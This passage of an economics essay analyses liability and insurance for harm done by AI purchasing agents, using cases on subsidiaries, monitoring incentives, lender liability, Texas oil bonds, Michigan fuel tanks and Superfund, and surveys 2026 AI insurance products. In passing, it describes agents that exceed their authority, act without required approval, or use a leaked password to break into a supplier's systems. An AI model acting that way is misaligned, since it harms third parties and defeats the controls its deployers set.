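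Arbel and colleagues are right about one important group of cases. If every agent saved the wholesaler much more than $50,000, and no safer agent existed, liability would not change the wholesaler's behaviour. It would only move money from the wholesaler to the supplier after the harm. There may be good reasons to do that other than deterrence. Their proposal to limit owners' liability would also weaken deterrence in the other cases. If the four agents belonged to an AI-run company with $200,000, each would add at most $1,000 a year to the company's expected damages, so the company would run the fourth.

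The argument that liability leads to the right amount of activity is weaker for governments and some charities. A business that has to pay for accidents raises its prices or does less, but a city can raise taxes or cut something else. Kraakman cites work by Kramer and Sykes that finds no reason to expect the right amount of activity to result. For a city that uses agents to process housing claims, liability may therefore be useful mainly as a reason to take care.

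### Moving the risk to a subsidiary

A wealthy company can make itself judgment-proof too. The wholesaler, with its $12 million, could set up a subsidiary with $200,000 to run the agent. Unless a court makes the parent pay, the subsidiary can lose at most $200,000, so an unmonitored agent costs it an expected $4,000 a year in damages and makes a profit of $126,000. The supplier bears the other $196,000 of expected harm. The wholesaler makes more this way than it could in its own name, under either strict liability or negligence.

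Shipping companies behaved in much this way around the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills. According to van ’t Veld and colleagues, some oil companies announced that they would carry less oil to America in their own ships. A Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Companies with a single ship owned 29.6 percent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 percent by 1991, though some of that rise may have come before anyone was considering the act.

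Even a company with one tanker has a valuable ship to lose, while a company that only runs an AI agent may have little more than a software licence and a rented server. The AI company is also much quicker to set up. I expect the problem to be worse for AI agents than for oil, unless the law reaches the parent company or requires insurance.

### Reasons not to look

The wholesaler has assumed until now that it will always get caught. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen showed in 1994 that this assumption matters, because a company that watches for wrongdoing also produces evidence of it. Kraakman explains that monitoring lowers the company's expected liability by preventing some wrongs, but also makes the company more likely to have to pay for the wrongs that still happen. If the second effect is larger, strict liability discourages monitoring.

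For example, suppose the supplier has a 20 percent chance of tracing an unmonitored agent to the wholesaler. If the wholesaler monitors the agent, that chance rises to 90 percent because monitoring creates logs that a court can order the wholesaler to hand over.

- Expected damages without monitoring: 0.02 × 0.2 × $10 million = $40,000
- Expected damages with monitoring: 0.005 × 0.9 × $10 million = $45,000

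Monitoring prevents three-quarters of the harm but raises the wholesaler's expected damages, so the wholesaler would reject it even if it were free. It actually costs $100,000. The wholesaler will therefore deploy the agent without monitoring, for a profit of $90,000.

Arlen was writing about corporate crime, but Kraakman thinks the argument also covers civil wrongs that are hard to detect from outside. Much of what AI agents do is also hard to detect from outside. Kraakman also cites Chu and Qian, who found a related problem in cases where the victim has to prove that an employee was careless, because the employer has the best evidence and a strong incentive to withhold it. The managers who didn't report the Navy Yard shooter had a similar incentive, although they gave other reasons.

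Kraakman and Arlen later suggested three kinds of solution. The law can stop anyone from using a company's own monitoring records against it, adjust the penalty to cancel out the extra liability that monitoring brings, or combine a duty to monitor with some strict liability for the harm itself. The first two wouldn't be enough in the wholesaler's case, because monitoring would cost $100,000 even if it brought no liability, while an unmonitored agent costs only $40,000 in expected damages. The combined rule could work. If running an agent unmonitored carried an expected penalty of more than $105,000, whether or not anything went wrong, the wholesaler would prefer monitoring, and if its gain from the agent were $130,000, it would give up the agent. Somebody would have to check for monitoring before any harm occurred, though, and an inspector or an insurer is better suited to that than a court.

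Kraakman describes a complication that is less important for software. Strictly liable companies may threaten to investigate their employees, but the employees suspect that the company won't carry out an investigation that could only hurt it. Such a threat wouldn't deter an AI agent anyway, so only actual monitoring counts.

### Making lenders liable

The economist Rohan Pitchford showed in 1995 that making a bank pay for harm when the company it lends to can't may increase the risk of accidents. The reason resembles Sykes's point about the contractor with the smaller fee.

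Suppose the owner of a start-up has no money and borrows $1 million to run purchasing agents for other firms. She will earn $2 million this year unless an agent does $10 million of harm, in which case the start-up fails and she gets nothing. The chance of that harm is 5 percent if she is careless and 2 percent if she does extra work that she would want $25,000 to do. The bank can't see how hard she works. To keep the numbers simple, suppose also that it charges just enough to break even on average.

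| | Bank not liable | Bank liable for the full $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment the bank needs if she is careful | $1.02 million | $1.22 million |
| What she keeps if nothing goes wrong | $980,000 | $776,000 |
| What the extra work is worth to her (3 percent of that) | $29,400 | $23,300 |
| Does she do it? | Yes | No |

The bank recovers its expected liability by raising the repayment it collects in good years, because there is nothing to collect in bad ones. The owner then has less to gain from a good year, so she stops doing the extra work, and the risk of harm rises from 2 to 5 percent. The bank foresees this and raises the repayment again, to about $1.58 million. The owner still borrows, because she keeps $421,000 in a good year.

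Pitchford concluded that partial liability can work better than full liability. In this example, the bank could be liable for up to about $7.1 million and the owner would still take care. The victim would then recover most of the loss, and the risk would stay at 2 percent.

The result holds only if the bank can't see what the owner does. A bank that could read the agents' logs would make monitoring a condition of the loan. The result is a warning for anyone who wants to hold investors, underwriters or other backers liable for AI companies they don't supervise. But it isn't a case against lender liability in general, since full liability would still stop loans to start-ups that do more harm than good.

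### Would sponsors restrict agents too tightly?

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026), a proposal for AI agents that trade and hold money on a blockchain, objects that sponsors with full liability would control their agents too tightly, "limiting agent potential". The paper offers no model or data to support this. Despite this objection, it recommends relying on sponsors at first and moving gradually to insurance and to stakes that the agents themselves put up.

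The prediction that sponsors will tighten control is surely correct, since liability is meant to make them do so, but tighter control is not necessarily excessive. Suppose the agent saves $160,000, and the wholesaler can have an employee approve every order instead of just monitoring the agent. The delays and the employee's time cost $130,000, and the risk falls to 0.1 percent, which adds $10,000 in expected harm. The total is $140,000, or $10,000 less than with monitoring, so a strictly liable wholesaler will choose approval. The agent then has less freedom, but the wholesaler and the supplier together are better off.

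Sponsors control agents too tightly when other people bear the losses from that control. Suppose monitoring alone would bring the shops $60,000 of benefits, and the delays from approval would halve them. Everyone together would gain $70,000 with monitoring alone and $50,000 with approval, but the wholesaler chooses approval because it ignores the shops' benefits. Xu's objection is strongest for uses like this, where much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay the sponsor.

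The paper's alternatives don't avoid the trade-off. An insurer that can observe the wholesaler's controls will charge more for a loosely supervised agent, so the wholesaler has the same reasons to tighten them. A stake of $50,000 would loosen control, but by leaving suppliers to bear the risk. The wholesaler's expected loss from an unmonitored agent would be only $1,000 a year, so it wouldn't spend $100,000 on monitoring.

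Sponsors are more likely to be too cautious when the liable person is an employee. Kraakman cites Chapman's argument that holding the company liable, and not its managers, keeps managers from complying excessively out of fear for themselves. The wholesaler weighs the damages against $160,000 of savings. An employee who could lose her house if the agent misbehaves gets none of those savings, so it is sensible for her to switch the agent off.

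## Evidence on caution when firms must pay or insure

In theory, a firm that becomes liable for harm can take more care, do less of the risky work, or leave it to someone who couldn't pay for the damage. Economists have studied what firms did in three American cases, involving oil wells in Texas, fuel tanks in Michigan and factories owned by larger companies. In each case, a law or court ruling changed what some firms would have to pay but did not affect similar firms, at least for a time, so the economists could compare the two groups.

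### Oil producers in Texas

When an oil well stops producing, somebody has to plug it, or it may leak methane and contaminate groundwater. A small producer can avoid the cost by going bankrupt or walking away, which leaves the state with an "orphan" well. In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas producers to take out a bond or similar cover. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers based their prices on each driller's safety record and ability to pay for damage, so a careless driller with little money could expect a high premium.

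Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effects of the bond requirement. It began in March 2002, but each producer had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence, in a month assigned by the state. Producers therefore didn't choose when the requirement first applied to them. In September 2002, for example, roughly half of them needed a bond and the rest didn't yet.

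The table uses figures from Boomhower's online appendix and gives the share of producers that left the industry each year, counting from March.

| Size of producer | 2001 | 2002 (bonds introduced) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

The smallest fifth of producers had revenue below about $27,000 a year. Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the overall exit rate by about 5 to 7 percentage points, and a comparison with producers in Louisiana gives 7.5 points. Exit rates then fell below their earlier level, so some of the producers that left in 2002 would probably have left soon anyway.

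Output fell by about 5 percent among the smallest 80 percent of producers once they needed a bond. Licence renewals in other years had no measurable effect on output. The smallest 60 percent of producers also transferred 15.6 percent of their leases (plots where they had the right to drill) in the year the rule came in, compared with 9 percent in the years around it. Most of the production that small firms gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower thinks that production may have been doing more harm than good.

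Environmental problems fell by much more than output did. Departing producers left behind 65 percent fewer orphan wells per lease, and violations of water protection rules fell by 25 percent. Small producers accounted for the drop in violations, while large ones hardly changed. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69 percent across the state, or by 51 percent in the comparison with Louisiana. But Boomhower couldn't reliably match the blowouts to particular firms, so it is unclear how much of that fall came from small producers.

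Drillers took more care, small producers produced slightly less, and business moved to larger firms. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from care, because the drillers with the worst records were also the most likely to leave. Whether it came from care or from those exits matters little to people whose water comes from a nearby well. It matters more to a government that wants small firms to survive, because the price of a bond includes the insurer's own costs and can drive out some firms that were worth keeping.

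Oil and gas wells are often sold to firms less able to pay for clean-up. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), about 8 percent of wells change operator in a typical year, and the least valuable ones tend to go to smaller companies. Five years after a sale, a well that no longer produced was 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than one that hadn't changed hands. Some of these sales make sense, because a small firm with low costs can keep an old well going for longer. Sellers may also have sold the wells that were most expensive to plug. But the pattern is what one would expect if some large firms were using sales to pass clean-up costs to companies that would never pay them.

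### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Under federal rules from the late 1980s, owners of underground fuel tanks in the United States, including gas stations, had to carry at least $1 million of coverage for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide it. An owner typically paid $100 a year per tank, whatever the tank's age or condition, and a fuel tax covered most of the cost. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so tank owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995.

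The private insurers charged according to risk. At one insurer, Zurich, a new tank with double walls cost $185 a year to cover, while one with a single wall that was over 35 years old cost $1,850. Zurich added 10 to 20 percent if the station had leaked before. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, calculate that a station with three 25-year-old tanks would save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early. In their example, doing the work a year sooner cost the owner about $2,700.

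Yin and colleagues compared how many facilities in each state reported a leak before and after the change.

| | Leaks per 100 facilities per year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities per year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks became rarer everywhere because federal technical standards were phasing out old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's. Over eight years, that difference comes to about 3,200 fewer leaks and $400 million less in clean-up costs.

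This comparison probably overstates the effect in Michigan somewhat, because the state started with older tanks and a higher leak rate and so had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as in Illinois, it would have reached about 3.5. The actual rate was 0.95 lower than that, or roughly 2,000 fewer leaks instead of 3,200. That is still a large effect for a change in who sold the insurance.

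The requirement doesn't seem to have reduced the number of gas stations. Between 1990 and 2003, the share of facilities still operating fell from 90 to 34 percent in Michigan and from 88 to 31 percent in Illinois. The states differed in which facilities closed. About half of Michigan's improvement over Illinois came from facilities that stayed open throughout, which suggests their owners took more care. The other half came from leak-prone facilities closing.

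The main worry is that owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues doubt this because inspectors visited 30 to 40 percent of facilities a year in both Michigan and Illinois, the fine for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day, and gas station buyers normally test the soil first. But they admit that hard data on unreported leaks are scarce. Also, only Michigan changed its rule, so even with thousands of facilities in the data, anything else that happened only there at about that time could have affected the result. Nine more states had closed their funds by 2007, and Yin and colleagues suggest repeating the study there.

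The Michigan study compares a flat price for insurance with a price that depended on risk. Owners had cover for leaks both before and after 1995, so the study doesn't compare firms that were liable with firms that weren't.

### Parent companies and their subsidiaries

The US Superfund law makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up. Cleaning up a site on the government's priority list costs $43 million on average, enough to bankrupt many subsidiaries. Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when the parent company had to pay instead. In some regions, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. In others, it was normally liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example by using the subsidiary to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader rules. Since then, a parent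 has had to pay only if it abused the corporate form or ran the polluting facility itself.

The ruling reduced parents' exposure in the first group of regions and changed little in the second. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to study plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies between 1994 and 2003. They compared plants with the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals, across the two groups of regions.

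Over the five years after the ruling, plants whose parent companies had gained protection put 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than other plants. They also took 15 to 17 percent fewer steps to cut pollution from production, such as modifying equipment. Their output and employment didn't measurably change. In a 2018 draft of the paper, Akey and Appel also reported that companies hadn't simply moved pollution from one plant to another. So plants took less care when their parent companies' liability fell.

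The increase in pollution came mainly from subsidiaries in weaker financial health. This supports liability as the explanation, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary can't pay for its own clean-ups. Some other change in those regions could explain the pattern only if it affected weak subsidiaries more than strong ones.

An effect of 5 to 9 percent is modest, but the ruling removed only part of the pressure on these plants. Another federal law still regulated waste at operating sites, and many subsidiaries could pay their own bills. The data are also limited, because plants report their own emissions and nearly 85 percent of the entries show no ground pollution. The earlier work that Akey and Appel cite is mixed. Alberini and Austin found fewer environmental accidents under strict liability, while Shapira and Zingales argued that companies can pollute even when they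 are well aware of their liability.

### How far the results apply to AI agents

Each of these studies bears on a different problem with making deployers answer for their agents. The Superfund study is most relevant to the wholesaler that moves its purchasing agent into a subsidiary with $200,000. If factories spent less on pollution control once their parent companies were protected from liability, an incentive that isn't specific to chemicals, a company will probably spend less on monitoring an agent when only a subsidiary can lose money.

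The Texas results suggest that compulsory cover would push some small deployers out of the market and that larger ones would take over much of their work. In Texas this was an improvement because the larger oil firms had better environmental records. The same may not be true of AI, because a large company may have better security staff but may also give its agents access to far more systems.

The Michigan results are the hardest to carry over to AI agents, because they depended on insurers knowing which tanks were dangerous. Steel corrodes at a fairly predictable rate, and anyone can find out a tank's age and how many walls it has. It is much harder to tell how risky an AI agent is, or whether the wholesaler monitors it. An insurer that can't tell has to charge everyone about the same, so its policy will have much the same effect on care as the Illinois state fund.

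However, insurers may be able to price coverage without understanding the model itself. They could base prices on what an agent is allowed to do, much as Zurich charged less for a double-walled tank. For example, an agent that can't pay more than $500 without approval will usually cost less to insure than one with no limit.

There are two other reasons to be cautious about applying the tank evidence to AI agents. A leaking tank stays under a known owner's land, whereas harm from an AI agent can be hard to notice or trace. Also, the average tank leak cost $125,000, so insurers could learn from thousands of moderate losses, but they may not get that chance with a flaw shared by many copies of an agent.

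I expect deployers to respond in the same direction as the oil firms and tank owners, but the percentages from these studies aren't forecasts for AI.

### Insurance for AI agents in late 2026

Companies already have insurance that might cover some of the harm an AI agent causes. A general liability policy typically covers claims for injuries and damaged property, and a cyber policy covers the costs of events such as hacking. Insurers wrote most of these policies without AI agents in mind and are now changing them.

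Some insurers are excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, reports that these exclusions are spreading. Other insurers are rewriting their definitions. Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, report that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among those reviewing their cyber policies. One question is whether an AI system acting on its own counts as an attacker. Most cyber policies are written to cover a particular security event, such as an employee stealing data. If the wholesaler's agent used its own valid login to delete the wholesaler's records, that might not count as such an event.

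Excluding AI from a wealthy company's general insurance policy could make the company more careful. If the policy had covered AI mistakes at a price that didn't depend on them, the company had little financial reason to prevent them. With the exclusion, it bears those losses itself. A company with few assets has much less to lose, so the main result may be that its victims go unpaid. Texas avoided this problem by making the insurance compulsory.

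Insurers also sell separate cover for AI. Rooprai and Saini name Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL, whose policies cover risks such as a model performing worse than promised, producing false information or infringing intellectual property.

Cowbell, an American insurer of small and medium-sized businesses, has announced a policy designed for agents that act. It goes on sale on 1 January 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes the trigger, which Cowbell calls an "AI Incident". It includes an agent that:

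- goes beyond what it has authority to do
- acts without an approval it needed
- exposes data without permission
- gives inaccurate or unsafe output
- fails to stay within the company's controls

Manipulation by an outsider, a gradual change in the model's behaviour and discrimination can also trigger the policy. It may then pay for the company's own losses, such as the cost of investigating, money the agent sent to the wrong person, or charges run up by an agent stuck in a loop. It may also pay for legal defence and damages if someone sues the company, and for some fines where the law allows.

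The break-in at the supplier would almost certainly be an AI Incident, because nobody authorized the purchasing agent to use the leaked password. But the policy covers outsiders' losses through claims against the insured company. Like an ordinary guarantee, it would therefore pay the supplier nothing if the wholesaler wasn't liable. Insurance Journal's list of covered claims includes property damage but not purely financial loss, and the supplier's deleted orders might count as the latter. The list isn't complete, so coverage would depend on the policy's wording.

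The trigger may encourage companies to write down what their agents are authorized to do, because a company can show that its agent exceeded its authority only if there is a record of it. A wholesaler that had set a clear spending limit and listed approved systems would find it much easier to make a claim than one that had just told its agent to buy parts cheaply. There would still be more room for dispute than in the automatic scheme that checks an agent's log against a fixed rule.

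A start-up called Harbor builds controls more directly into its product. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), Harbor lists every agent a company runs, measures the risk of each, and blocks decisions that break the company's own rules. It reassesses an agent's risk whenever the model, tools or data change, and insures the risk that remains. If this works as described, it would keep vetting from going out of date. Harbor also argues that an insurer that pays for losses has every reason to measure them properly, which is a good argument as long as Harbor itself bears a substantial part of the losses.

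These are sellers' descriptions of their own products, not evidence that customers have fewer losses. Cowbell's policy can't have prevented any losses yet, because nobody can buy it until January. Harbor says that insurers lack the claims history they need to price the risk. Even if an insurer later reported that its customers had few incidents, the reason might be that it had turned away risky applicants, as bail agents seem to do with some defendants. Yin and colleagues could separate the effect of care from the effect of selection only because they had records on every tank in the state, including the ones that closed.

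### Whether liability changes how companies use agents

The risk of having to pay may already make companies more cautious about AI agents, but none of the evidence isolates the effect of liability. Some businesses are reluctant to let agents log in, which the head of Arkose Labs blamed on legal uncertainty. Some developers may also require human review before they agree to cover a customer's losses. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted some of their own work after the incidents of 2026, but both faced bad publicity and had their own safety reasons, so their decisions are weak evidence of what a change in liability alone would have done.

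Asking managers wouldn't settle whether liability makes firms more cautious. A manager who cites liability as the reason for delaying an agent may also doubt that the agent works, and legal risk is the more respectable reason to give. A better test would compare companies before and after a rule change that applied to only some of them.

One such date is 9 December 2026, when the European Union's new product liability rules start to apply. Researchers could check whether developers delay products in Europe, remove features there or add more approval steps than they do elsewhere. Other European rules on AI are changing too, so it would be hard to attribute any difference to the liability rules alone. Researchers would also learn more about developers than about deployers.

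Insurers could run a better test. Business policies usually last a year and come up for renewal in different months, as oil licences did in Texas. Suppose an insurer required customers renewing from March onwards to make their agents wait for approval before deleting data or paying a new recipient. By September, about half of its customers would be under the new rule. The insurer could then compare how many incidents each group had, how many agents each was running, and how many customers had left for a less demanding insurer. It would need to count harm reported by outsiders as well as its customers' own claims, because a company that fears a higher premium has a reason not to report incidents.
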